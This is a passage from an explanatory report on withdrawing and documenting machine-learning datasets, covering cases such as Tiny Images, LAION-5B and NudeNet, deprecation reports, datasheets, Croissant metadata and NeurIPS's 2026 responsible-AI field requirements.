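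Prabhu and Birhane had recommended removing the offensive categories, as ImageNet's team was doing. The creators instead withdrew the whole dataset at the end of June 2020. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they explained that the dataset was too large, and its 32-by-32-pixel images too small, for people to check the contents reliably by eye. They asked everyone to stop using the dataset and delete their copies, and Biometric Update reported that they promised never to put it back online.

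By their reasoning, the choice between correction and withdrawal depends on whether anyone could find the remaining faults, which is a fair test. A team can delete a bad label in a minute, but it cannot confirm that 79 million pictures are acceptable when they are too blurry to judge.

Tiny Images continued to circulate after its withdrawal, and Luccioni and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both derived from it, remained in use. CIFAR-10's ten categories are animals and vehicles, so the slurs in Tiny Images are no reason to abandon it. Other derivatives might have inherited them, so a withdrawal notice should list the derivatives it covers.

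### LAION-5B

LAION-5B, the German nonprofit's list of 5.85 billion image addresses and captions, was a much harder case because some of its contents were illegal. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it linked to child sexual abuse material. According to 404 Media, he found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them.

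The researchers searched for abuse images without viewing them. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that they mainly used software that compares an image's digital fingerprint with the fingerprints that child-protection organisations keep of known abuse images. They reported matches to the responsible centres in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed the matches where possible.

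LAION took the dataset down the same day, along with its smaller predecessor LAION-400M. LAION (2023) called this a temporary step and added, after talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that the GDPR required the immediate deletion of the illegal material. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint has some merit, because people who find a security flaw usually tell whoever can fix it before making it public. An earlier warning would have let LAION act before the news drew attention to the dataset.

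The correction took more than eight months. On 30 August 2024 LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, which has about 5.5 billion entries. The Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation had supplied lists of fingerprints of known and suspected abuse material. LAION already had fingerprints of its own images from an earlier project, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. It also removed links Human Rights Watch had reported because they led to photographs that might reveal private information about children. Re-LAION-5B comes in two versions, and the stricter one also leaves out most legal sexual content. Users must state their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading either.

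LAION calls its count of 2,236 links an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then. The bound covers only material that the partner organisations had already catalogued. Comparing fingerprints cannot detect an image that nobody has reported, so the cleaned dataset is free of known abuse material but may still contain some that is unreported.

People who still hold the old list can use the new one to delete whatever LAION removed, without looking at it. PBS reported in December 2023 that Stanford also wanted platforms to stop offering a model trained on the old list, an earlier version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It stayed on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024, when the company Runway removed it. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway described this as the planned retirement of research models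 that it no longer maintained. In the same article, Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but said that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". Runway's removal ended one source of downloads, but people who had already downloaded the model kept it.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found a similar problem in NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images for training software that detects nudity. Its report, *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, describes nearly 680 images that the centre knew or suspected to be abusive or harmful material involving minors. The dataset had been online since June 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it or used a model trained on it. Of the 50 works that the centre examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the model. The host removed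 the images at the centre's request, but this did not change the model.

Another case led publishers to withdraw papers. In 2019 a retired engineer downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children, half of them from websites about autism, and uploaded them to the data-sharing site Kaggle to train programs to recognise autistic children by their faces. Nobody had confirmed any of the diagnoses. Kaggle had removed the dataset by May 2022, but the engineer reposted it elsewhere and other users posted copies. In November 2025 Springer Nature began to retract 38 publications that had used it, on the grounds that the data was unreliable and that its creator had collected it without consent or ethical approval. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* found at least 90 publications that cited some version of the dataset. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's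 *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*, the engineering association IEEE attached expressions of concern to 25 articles, and several papers from other publishers remained available and unretracted.

Three years after Kaggle removed the dataset, Springer Nature searched its own catalogue for every version of it. Kaggle's removal had not led anyone to do this. The process is slow and comes long after the harm, but it puts a warning where readers of the research will see it.

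The clearest recent example of a company deleting its models involves Clarifai, which asked the dating site OkCupid for user photos in 2014 to train face recognition. The FTC alleged that OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million photos without restricting what it could do with them, and settled with OkCupid in March 2026. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified in April that it had deleted the data, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on it. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models there had been or how long they had been in use. Twelve years had passed since the transfer, so Clarifai may already have gotten most of its use out of the models.

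The Clarifai case is somewhat encouraging for the woman in the portrait dataset because it shows that a company can delete a face-recognition model. But the deletion took a newspaper investigation, a federal agency's involvement and a political dispute, and outsiders still have to rely mostly on the company's statement that it happened.

### A deprecation report for the portraits

Luccioni and colleagues developed their framework after studying six deprecated or partly deprecated datasets. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and a dataset of transgender people's videos had given no explanation on their websites. According to the notice for MegaFace, a large collection of faces from Flickr, the project had met its goals and the dataset was a burden to maintain. The notice appeared shortly after a newspaper had suggested that the dataset broke an Illinois privacy law. Only the creators of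 Tiny Images had publicly told people to stop using the data.

Under the framework, whoever withdraws a dataset publishes a report with six parts. The last column shows what the university might write for the portraits.

| Part | What it covers | The portrait dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The risks, and who bears them | The people pictured never agreed, and the age labels are wrong for one ethnic group |
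| Execution and mitigation | How access will end, how users will hear of it, and which derivatives it affects | The platform puts this report in place of the files. The university writes to the company and to the makers of the two known derivatives |
| Appeal | Who can object, how, and who decides | A research group in the middle of a study may ask for more time within 30 days, and gets an answer within 15 |
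| Timeline | When each step happens | Downloads stop today. The university decides about remaining uses after the appeals |
| Access afterwards | Who may still see the data, and for what purpose | Approved auditors only, and never to train a model |
| Publication check | What authors must declare to conferences | Authors with permission attach it to their paper, and others may not use the portraits |

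Luccioni and colleagues give an invented example, a collection of six million scraped faces called FaceFeels. Its laboratory had recorded the email address of everyone who downloaded it and could write to them all. The student kept no such list, so the university can contact only the users it knows about. The FaceFeels laboratory also leaves its files online for 30 days after the announcement. That would be a mistake for the portraits, because an announcement may prompt people to copy them while they can. The framework allows faster action where the harm is continuing.

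To keep the report accessible after the files have gone, Luccioni and colleagues suggest giving every dataset a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code like those used for journal articles. They cite research that found DOIs for only about 3 per cent of computer-vision datasets. They also want a conference such as NeurIPS or a professional body to run a central register of deprecated datasets, where people could report problems they discover. If a dataset's creators have disappeared, someone else has to act. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes letting government agencies, industry groups and public-interest groups deprecate a benchmark themselves, provided they are open about their motives.

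In 2024, *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* observed that there was still no standard process for withdrawing datasets and that creators often withdrew them without explanation. One obstacle to explaining is legal, since a university that writes "the people pictured never agreed" may be supplying evidence against itself. Luccioni and colleagues accept that creators may sometimes have to be vague. However, the laboratory that made a derivative of the portraits needs to know the reason, because better age labels would resolve one of the complaints but would not help the woman.

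### Deleting the data or keeping it for audits

Deleting a dataset also destroys evidence. If the man whom the age-estimation program locked out sues the company, his lawyers could use the portraits and their labels to help trace the error. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, whose criticism led to the changes in ImageNet, worried about "disappearing datasets" because researchers need to be able to study datasets that have shaped systems people meet in daily life. Prabhu and Birhane likewise defend open access to large image datasets because it makes audits possible. The case of LAION-5B supports their argument, since Stanford could examine the dataset only because LAION had published it. Outside researchers can't examine training data this way when a company keeps it secret.

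Withdrawing a dataset also prevents other researchers from repeating old experiments. They cannot substitute similar pictures, because scores can change considerably on new data, as they did when Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set. For a dataset like DukeMTMC, nobody can properly check a published score without using footage that its creators should not have released.

The woman could reasonably object that even a locked archive keeps a copy of her portrait. She never agreed to help with anyone's research, and archives leak. Many audits also don't need the original data. An auditor can check whether the company's program misjudges the ages of one ethnic group by testing it on volunteers whose ages are known. The portraits are necessary only for tracing the cause of the errors or checking a claim about the dataset itself.

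These arguments lead to different answers for different material. Nobody should keep an archive of child sexual abuse images for the sake of reproducibility, and the fingerprints held by child-protection organisations are enough for checking other datasets. Tiny Images or the portraits could stay in a restricted archive for a fixed period, without the pictures of anyone who has asked for removal. Rerunning old experiments would then give slightly different scores, which seems a minor drawback.

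In the FaceFeels example, the laboratory that made the dataset keeps the restricted copy and approves each request. This is convenient, but it lets the laboratory decide who may investigate its own mistakes. A university library or an established data repository would be a better keeper, with a committee from outside the laboratory judging requests. Luccioni and colleagues suggest involving libraries and ethics boards, but only to help with identifiers and reports. The keeper needs money for secure storage and a date for reviewing whether anyone still needs the data.

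An easier option is to destroy the pictures and keep their fingerprints with the labels. The university could then check whether another dataset contains the same portraits, much as LAION checked its links. The fingerprints would have to still match after a picture is cropped or resized, because people who make derivatives routinely do both.

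## Documentation: what the standard forms record

A deprecation report covers the end of a dataset's life. Creators have to document the earlier stages themselves, and since 2018 researchers have designed several standard forms to help them. If the student had filled one in honestly, the company could have learned before building anything that the ages in the portrait dataset were crowdworkers' guesses.

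### What documentation is for

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) compares a dataset with an electronic component, which comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Documentation for a dataset shows users how it was made, so they can judge whether it suits their task. Creators who have to write down the risks may notice one in time to change the plan. Other people can check the record, and it can also help journalists, policymakers and the people whose data it describes. Researchers who cannot get the data can use the description to build a similar dataset.

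These aims sometimes conflict. A program that counts the photographs in a folder saves work, but it also lets the creator fill in the answer without thinking about the dataset. For this reason, Gebru and colleagues do not want datasheets automated. Other researchers object that long answers in prose are hard for software to search and compare.

### Datasheets

A datasheet has 57 questions in seven groups, which roughly follow the stages of a dataset's life:

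- Motivation (4 questions): why the creators made the dataset, for whom, and with whose money.
- Composition (16): what the items are, what is missing or wrong, and whether a reader could identify anyone.
- Collection process (12): who collected the data, when, how and for what pay, whether anyone reviewed the ethics, and whether the people concerned knew and consented.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling (4): what the creators changed, and whether they kept the raw data.
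- Uses (6): what people have done with the dataset, and what they should not do with it.
- Distribution (7): how others can get it, and under what licences and restrictions.
- Maintenance (8): who looks after it, how to reach them, and what happens to errors and old versions.

Each group ends with "Any other comments?" The other 50 questions are specific, and creators may skip any that do not apply. The questions about people apply to many datasets, because Gebru and colleagues count any text that people wrote as data about people.

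Gebru and colleagues revised the wording for about two years, partly with product teams at two large American technology companies. They dropped an early version's separate section on law and ethics because teams were more likely to answer those questions alongside the relevant stage of the work. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead. For example, a creator can report whether people received notice without judging whether the notice satisfied the law.

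To show how the form works, Gebru and colleagues filled it in for a collection of 2,000 film reviews by Bo Pang and Lillian Lee. They chose this dataset largely because its documentation was exemplary. Even so, they had to answer "Unknown" when the form asked who collected the reviews, what the collectors were paid, when they did the work, and whether there was any ethical review. Outsiders often cannot recover such facts years later. In a template for the form, Gebru and colleagues recommend reading every question before collecting any data and answering each during the relevant stage.

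### Data statements, nutrition labels and data cards

The linguist Emily Bender and the information scientist Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets in 2018. These datasets need more detailed documentation because "English" could mean tweets by teenagers in Lagos or hospital notes from Boston, and a model trained on one may fail on the other. *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) describes a second version with 15 elements, including the language varieties, the speakers' and annotators' backgrounds, the situation in which people spoke or wrote, and technical faults in the recording or copying.

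The revision came mainly from a 2020 workshop at which 38 practitioners from 16 countries documented 29 datasets of their own. One participant interviewed another about a dataset, and the person who knew it wrote the answers. McMillan-Major and colleagues found that an outsider's questions drew out a useful level of detail. Dataset creators can easily forget what a stranger does not know, so even a student working alone could benefit from having a colleague ask questions for an hour.

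*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018), meant for readers with less time, borrowed the look of American food labels and proposed software that would generate some parts from the data and ask a person for the rest. The designers reorganised the label around intended use after interviewing data scientists, who usually start from a question they want to answer. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (2022) describes a version in which a reader picks a use from a list and sees the relevant warnings, though this works only for uses the label's makers have thought of. Someone planning an age-verification product, for example, could get a warning about the portraits' labels without reading about the camera models.

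A data card is a structured summary with short answers. The template in *Data Cards* (2022) lists collection methods to choose from, such as scraping, surveys and paid crowdwork, along with "Unknown". For each method used, the creator gives the source and dates and lists which of the collected data the team included and which it excluded. Hugging Face has its own version, the dataset card, which appears on a dataset's page.

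| Form | Who fills it in | Intended readers | Main contents | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Dataset creators | Mainly experts choosing a dataset | The whole life of the dataset | Free text under 57 questions |
| Data statement | Creators of language datasets | Developers, and outsiders who need to understand the data | Speakers, annotators, language varieties and setting | Free text under 15 headings |
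| Nutrition label | Creators, with help from software | Experts and non-experts | An overview, and warnings for a chosen use | Interactive web page |
| Data card | Creators and their teams | People who work with the dataset during a project | Sources, methods, inclusions and exclusions | Short text and set options |
| Croissant file | The host or a program, then the creators | Software, and people who use it to search or load data | Files, structure and licence, plus the RAI fields | JSON |

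### How Croissant works

Croissant is a metadata format for machine-learning datasets from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. In *Croissant*, Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024) aimed for a dataset description that search engines and training software could use directly. Each description is a text file in JSON format, containing named fields and their values, such as "license" with the value "cc-by-4.0". The file accompanies the data without altering it.

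The description has four layers. Akhtar and colleagues illustrate them with PASS, a large image dataset with no people in it:

1. The metadata layer gives general facts such as the dataset's name, description, licence and version.
2. The resource layer lists the files. PASS has archives of pictures and a table of information about them. Each file has a web address and a checksum, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
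3. The structure layer explains how the files fit together. A PASS record combines a picture with details from the matching row of the table, which software finds through a code in the picture's file name.
4. The semantic layer explains what the values mean. In PASS, two columns of numbers are the latitude and longitude of one place. This layer can also mark which records are for training and which for testing.

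A program that reads a Croissant file can load the dataset with a few lines of code. If the file includes checksums, a user can also check whether a copy of the dataset is the version the file describes. This helps with governance because researchers who studied withdrawn datasets could not always tell which version a paper had used. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) strongly recommends checksums but does not require them.

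Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Harvard Dataverse generate the basic Croissant fields automatically when someone uploads a dataset, which explains how quickly the format has spread. In February 2026 MLCommons (2026) put the number of datasets with Croissant metadata at 700,000, and the Open Data Institute has since counted more than 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. Because platforms generate these files, the totals are weak evidence of how carefully creators document their data.

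*Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that writes a dataset's description file on the user's own computer, which suits hospital records that may not be uploaded to a public platform. The program produced valid files for 24 of the 25 NeurIPS 2025 datasets it was tried on. Where fields in its files matched those in the creators' files, the data types agreed 97.9 per cent of the time. The slowest timed run took 32 seconds, whereas writing a description by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes.

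The program still relies on a person for anything that is not in the files, such as the intended use. Given the portraits, it would correctly report 200,000 pictures and a table with columns for age and expression, but it could not determine whether the ages came from birth certificates or from strangers' guesses.

Version 1.1 of the format, published in January 2026, added two features that matter for governance. Creators can record provenance as a chain linking a dataset, file or single record to its sources, the processing steps, and the people or software responsible. They can also attach conditions of use in standard codes, such as "Non-Commercial Use". If every team that reused the portraits had filled in these fields, the start-up at the end of the chain could have quickly traced the photographers' restriction. Like a robots.txt file, however, a code restrains only people whose software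 reads it and who choose to comply, so MLCommons overstates its effect in describing Croissant as "an active enforcer of data governance".

### The Responsible AI fields

The Responsible AI (RAI) fields record what a dataset's creator knows about how it was made and its risks. Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, compared existing forms, including nutrition labels and data cards, and arrived at 20 fields. They argued that machines struggle to read documentation in ordinary prose. Language models have since weakened this argument, but fixed fields still let anyone see at once when an answer is missing.

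A good entry can be very informative. The sample entry for DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, gives the sex, generation and ethnicity of the 104 raters, and explains that the team recruited 123 and dropped 19 for poor work. The sample entry for ROOTS, BigScience's text collection, shows a weakness of the format. Its "biases" field is about safety ratings "for each conversation". ROOTS has no such ratings, and the text seems to belong to DICES. This mistake does little harm in an illustration, but software that only checks whether a field contains text would accept it in a real file too.

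NeurIPS made a minimum set of eight fields compulsory for papers that contribute a dataset in 2026. The hosting guidelines from NeurIPS (2026) define them roughly as follows:

- Limitations: where the data is weak or does not apply, and uses the creators advise against.
- Biases: which groups or situations the data over- or under-represents, and how that may affect a model.
- Personal or sensitive information: whether the data reveals things such as age, health, religion or political beliefs.
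- Use cases: what the data measures, the evidence that it does so, and the uses for which nobody has tested it.
- Social impact: likely benefits and harms, and what the creators have done about the harms.
- Synthetic data: yes or no.
- Source datasets: links to any datasets from which this one derives.
- Provenance activities: how the creators collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and which people or programs did the work.

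The first five come from the original 20 fields, and the last two use the provenance vocabulary that Croissant 1.1 adopted. The hosting platforms fill in none of the eight, so authors must add them by hand or with NeurIPS's online editor. Authors may refer readers to a section of the paper when an answer does not fit the format.

Leaving the fields out "may constitute grounds for rejection", according to the hosting guidelines. In practice, enforcement depends on reviewers, who receive an automatic report of which fields are present and judge the contents themselves. The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines (2026) ask them to respond in proportion to the problem. Authors can fix an unclear answer while the paper is under discussion, but reviewers should report serious gaps to the area chair, who oversees several papers. A field with only placeholder text can lead to rejection without a full review.

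### From encouragement to a requirement

NeurIPS took five years to reach this rule. When it opened its datasets track in 2021, it recommended that authors supply a datasheet, a data statement or a nutrition label, and it repeated the recommendation in 2022. Winata and colleagues report that authors had to name a valid licence from 2022 and disclose any use of large language models from 2023. In 2025 the track required Croissant's core fields but left the RAI fields optional.

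Few authors used them. In a review of that year, NeurIPS concluded that authors needed clearer instructions and that platforms should help to produce the entries. The track's chairs then made the minimum set compulsory. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) justify this in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* by saying that standard information about origins, limits and intended use reduces misuse and misleading conclusions. Authors got the instructions and the editor, but the platforms still filled in only the core fields.

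The track also changed its name that year, from Datasets and Benchmarks to Evaluations and Datasets. NeurIPS (2026) now expects authors to explain what claims a dataset can support, and does not consider a large collection of data sufficient by itself. The student would have had to explain that a high score on the portraits means a program's estimates match crowdworkers' judgments of how old people look, not necessarily people's actual ages.

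Other conferences required less when Winata and colleagues compared them in 2025. The main language-processing conferences encouraged authors to complete forms on responsible research. LREC, a conference on language resources, had authors disclose information about their datasets but set no standard format. Interspeech, a speech conference, introduced a checklist in 2024 that covered the languages, hours of audio, number of examples and distribution of labels. These details help readers compare datasets, but they do not show whether the speakers agreed to take part. The major computer-vision conferences had no such forms, so the student could have presented a dataset of 200,000 faces at one of them without filling out a form.

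### The portrait dataset, documented twice

NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* advises authors to be specific, for example by describing the actual distribution instead of writing "the dataset may contain demographic bias." The table shows how the student might fill in the eight fields with and without following that advice, using invented details for an invented dataset.

| Field | Evasive answer | Useful answer |
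|---|---|---|
| Limitations | The dataset may not suit every application. | The ages are strangers' guesses. We have not compared them with real ages. Do not use them to decide whether someone is a minor. |
| Biases | Like all web data, the dataset may contain some bias. | All pictures come from one site. In a sample of 1,000, about 700 people looked under 40. One worker labelled each face, and we did not test whether errors differ between ethnic groups. |
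| Personal or sensitive information | All images come from public web pages. | Every picture shows a face, and some captions give a name. Pictures may reveal ethnicity, religion or illness, and some show children. We contacted nobody pictured, and no ethics committee examined the project. |
| Use cases | Face analysis and related tasks. | Research on how closely programs match people's guesses about age and expression. The labels are not evidence of true age or of what anyone felt. |
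| Social impact | We hope the dataset will advance the field. | It may help researchers find errors in face analysis. Others could use it for surveillance, or for age checks that shut people out. The licence forbids commercial use, but anyone can download the files. |
| Synthetic data | No. | No. |
| Source datasets | None. | None. |
| Provenance activities | We gathered images online and obtained labels through crowdsourcing. | A script copied the pictures between January and March. Crowdworkers earned four cents a picture. We did not ask where they live. We did not check for computer-generated faces. |

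Software that checks for empty fields would accept both versions. The useful answers required little extra research apart from looking at 1,000 pictures. Most of them describe what the student did and did not do, and in the most valuable ones the student admits not knowing something. The student did not need to discover that the crowdworkers underestimated the ages of one ethnic group. The sentence "We have not compared them with real ages" would have been enough for the company to know that it had to test the labels itself.

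The student also has reasons to prefer the evasive version. Writing that nobody consented invites an ethics flag, and a reviewer with several papers to read may not notice vagueness. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward openness about limitations, which should help if they do it consistently. A conference could also give reviewers the two versions above as examples of what to send back and what to accept.

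### What the forms leave out

The NeurIPS minimum is much shorter than a datasheet, and it omits some information that matters to the woman who found her portrait. None of its eight fields is specifically about consent. The editor's guidance calls for the legal and ethical basis for including sensitive information, but a datasheet has separate questions on whether people were notified, consented and can withdraw consent. The minimum also omits the RAI field for a maintenance plan, which MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) defines as covering updates, maintainers and deprecation policies. A creator can therefore complete every compulsory field without telling her whom to write to. Adding consent and a maintenance plan would take a few more minutes per dataset, and the format already has a field for the plan.

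Even a full datasheet has gaps. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes a few more questions on security. Winata and colleagues argue more broadly that the forms describe a dataset without measuring its quality, so a bad dataset can have a complete datasheet. They propose scoring datasets on ten aspects, including annotation, quality checks and originality, with the help of language models. Scores might help reviewers who face hundreds of submissions. But Winata and colleagues tested their scheme on papers about datasets, so the scores also depend on what authors choose to report. Creators who expect a grade would also have less reason to dwell on their doubts.

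The forms record what creators did far better than why they did it or what they decided against. Data statements come closest to recording reasons, with a "curation rationale", and data cards list excluded data. Less common forms record more. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (2023), designed for data from online platforms, has researchers name alternative datasets and describe any difficulties during ethical review. In Hutchinson and colleagues' requirements document, a team lists whose needs it considered and how it resolved conflicts between those needs.

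In the student's case, the most important decision was to scrape 200,000 strangers' portraits when a few thousand volunteers might have been enough. Even the useful answers in the table omit that choice, which one more sentence could have recorded: "We considered recruiting 3,000 volunteers, but scraping was cheaper and faster." A reviewer who read that could have asked whether the saving justified using people's faces without their knowledge.

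## Documentation in practice: how much is recorded and whether it helps

Dataset creators can leave even a good documentation form blank or fill it with uninformative text. Several research teams have counted what dataset papers contain, but far fewer have examined how people write or read documentation.

### What dataset papers record

*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz et al., 2026) checked 602 papers about datasets, most of them popular datasets on Hugging Face, for the information needed to fill in 30 Croissant fields. Ten were general fields, such as the name and the licence, and the other 20 were the RAI fields. On average, a paper documented 19.2 of the 30.

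A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read every paper and either drafted an answer for each field or left the field empty. For 102 of the papers, at least three people then rated each draft against the paper, and their ratings determined the final answer. Nobody checked the drafts for the other 500, so the right-hand column is less reliable.

| Field | 102 papers checked by people | 500 papers read only by a model |
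|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 100% | 100% |
| Limitations | 95% | 90% |
| Biases | 74% | 49% |
| Social impact | 66% | 42% |
| Maintenance plan | 51% | 35% |
| Annotator demographics | 43% | 30% |
| Personal or sensitive information | 30% | 26% |
| Dates of collection | 26% | 21% |
| Licence | 24% | 19% |

Nearly every paper explains its dataset's purpose and limitations, as reviewers would expect of any paper. Far fewer describe the annotators, say whether the data is sensitive, or explain who will maintain it. The woman who found her portrait in the student's dataset would need a maintenance plan, and about half of the checked papers have none.

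The figures count only information given in the papers. A licence that appears only on the download page counts as missing, so fewer than three-quarters of these datasets may actually lack one. Some fields are also empty because they do not apply to the dataset. Only 4 per cent of the checked papers explain how the creators filled in missing values, but many datasets have no missing values.

In other ways the count overstates how well datasets are documented. Popular datasets tend to be better documented than obscure ones, and any answer counts, however little it says. The student's evasive sentence, "Like all web data, the dataset may contain some bias", would probably count as documenting bias.

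Part of the gap between the two columns also comes from how the fields were filled in. The checked papers documented 21.7 fields on average and the others 18.7, but nearly a third of that difference comes from one field, which records whether the creators still update the dataset. The human checkers had to decide this for every paper, while the model filled in the field only when a paper mentioned updates.

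### Who is the publisher?

The checkers usually agreed with one another, but not about who had published a dataset. Arda and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The checkers scored 0.96 on whether a dataset receives updates and −0.09 on its publisher. Some took "publisher" to mean the platform that hosts the files, while others took it to mean the conference or journal where the paper appeared, or the authors' institution. Arda and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the format's definition of "publisher", which seems right, since the same people had little trouble with other short fields.

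For the portraits, "publisher" could mean the public platform, the conference or the university. If a policy gave duties to a dataset's publisher, each of them could say that the policy meant one of the others. Separate fields for the host, the venue and the responsible institution would remove the ambiguity with almost no extra work.

### Counting files instead of answers

Metadata files are far more common than complete answers. Al Attrach and colleagues looked for a Croissant metadata file for each of the 497 papers that NeurIPS accepted for its 2025 dataset track, and retrieved one for 426 (85.7 per cent). But 72 papers gave no public address for a dataset, often because they presented a method or a way of running tests. All but two of the other 425 had a file.

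Nearly all the datasets had these files mostly because of where authors hosted their data. Hugging Face generates the files automatically, and 319 of the 321 datasets it hosted had one. The RAI fields were still optional that year, and the count doesn't show how many authors filled them in.

In an earlier review of the same track, from 2024, Yiwei Wu and colleagues found that only about 40 per cent of the dataset papers addressed ethical concerns, as Arda and colleagues report. Wu and colleagues also found that authors often described filtering and curation too vaguely for a reader to work out where the data had come from.

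Dataset cards on Hugging Face followed a similar pattern. In a 2024 study of more than 7,000 cards, Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou found that 86 per cent of the 100 most downloaded datasets had cards with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9 per cent of datasets with no downloads. Creators wrote at length about a dataset's contents and structure but very little about bias, social impact and other considerations for users. The platform has grown so much since then that the study is now mainly of historical interest. It also cannot show whether good cards attract users or whether creators improve a card once people start downloading the data.

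### What authors write when someone asks

Scientists outside machine learning publish datasets too, often in journals devoted to describing data. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) compared 4,041 papers from 2015 to mid-2023 in two such journals, *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*, with 232 NeurIPS dataset papers from 2021 to 2023. A language model extracted the answers in the table below from the papers. Some rows cover only papers to which the question applies, such as those with data about people.

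| What the paper records | Data journals | NeurIPS dataset papers |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on where the data applies | 8.1% | 65.1% |
| Social concerns, such as bias or privacy | 12.4% | 58.4% |
| How someone will maintain the data | 0.4% | 53.9% |
| Tools used for annotation | 73.7% | 95.6% |
| Who the data subjects are | 64.2% | 37.6% |
| Who collected the data | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Who annotated the data | 3.6% | 2.2% |

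Stating a dataset's limits can be very useful. One dataset on movement was published with a warning that two of the amputees had worn fewer electrodes than the others because there was not enough room, and that three had stopped early because of fatigue or pain. Without that warning, someone training a controller for artificial hands might have attributed the odd readings to the amputations.

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues think that authors mostly write what the submission guidelines ask for. The two journals, *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*, explicitly ask how others might reuse the data and how the authors collected it, and about 97 per cent of papers answer both questions. NeurIPS encouraged authors to use one of the standard forms, and 91 per cent of the papers came with an attachment documenting the dataset. Limits appear in 12.4 per cent of papers in *Scientific Data*, which has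 a "Usage notes" section where authors often put them, but in only 0.7 per cent of papers in *Data in Brief*.

This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the guidelines. The journals publish many gene sequences and soil measurements, whose authors may never have thought about machine learning, while NeurIPS authors expect others to train models on their data. The bottom two rows also fit the argument poorly. Datasheets include questions about who collected the data, and data statements include questions about the annotators, yet hardly any NeurIPS authors described either group. Authors seem to follow a recommendation on some questions and not on others, perhaps because they can describe a dataset's limits from memory but would have to ask a vendor about its annotators.

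The percentages also depend heavily on what counts as an answer. Arda and colleagues found annotator demographics in 43 per cent of the papers they checked, about 20 times the share of NeurIPS papers in which Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found a profile of the annotators. The two studies used different samples, but also different standards. Arda and colleagues counted "Graduate and undergraduate students" as demographics. For maintenance plans, which are easier to recognise, the two studies' figures are similar, at 51 and 54 per cent.

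### Does documentation make datasets accountable?

Most designers of documentation forms say they want to make datasets more transparent and the people behind them more accountable. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications about such forms and found that few designers had tested whether theirs had this effect. Documentation can make people accountable only if someone writes it, it is accurate, and it is read by someone willing and able to act on it.

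The counts above, which bear on the first condition, show that creators write a good deal but leave out much of what would help a person with a complaint. Interviews suggest some reasons. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company. They asked how each person documented data at work, then had everyone answer all the datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently used, and interviewed them again.

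The practitioners thought documentation was useful, especially for finding datasets and onboarding new colleagues. But they documented datasets inconsistently and were unsure how much detail to give. They cared more about whether the company had approved a dataset for a purpose than about whether anyone should use it for that purpose. When they could not answer a question, they typically did not ask anyone else. People who worked with data that arrived continuously were sometimes unsure what counted as the dataset.

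The practitioners did not connect the questions with the harms the questions were meant to reveal. Someone can accurately report that crowdworkers guessed the ages of people in a set of portraits without considering what will happen if a company uses the guesses to exclude people from a website. This finding weakens the case that documentation prompts reflection, though Heger and colleagues stress that they were not evaluating datasheets. They presented every question at once in a Word document, without the usual advice about when to answer each one.

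Researchers have given much less attention to the second condition, truth. None of the counts involved comparing a paper's description with the data itself. When researchers have checked particular statements, they have found many errors, such as the wrong licence labels on hosting sites and the machine translations that creators described as the work of native speakers. Even authors with good reason to be accurate leave things out. Funders want their support acknowledged, yet Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found that journals' metadata named funders less often than the papers' text did.

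Some false or missing answers probably come from ignorance rather than dishonesty. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues point out that a question about what annotators earned assumes that the person filling in the form can see contracts or personnel records. An engineer whose employer hired annotators through a vendor may have to guess or leave the answer blank. A user cannot tell a guess from a fact unless the engineer labels the guess.

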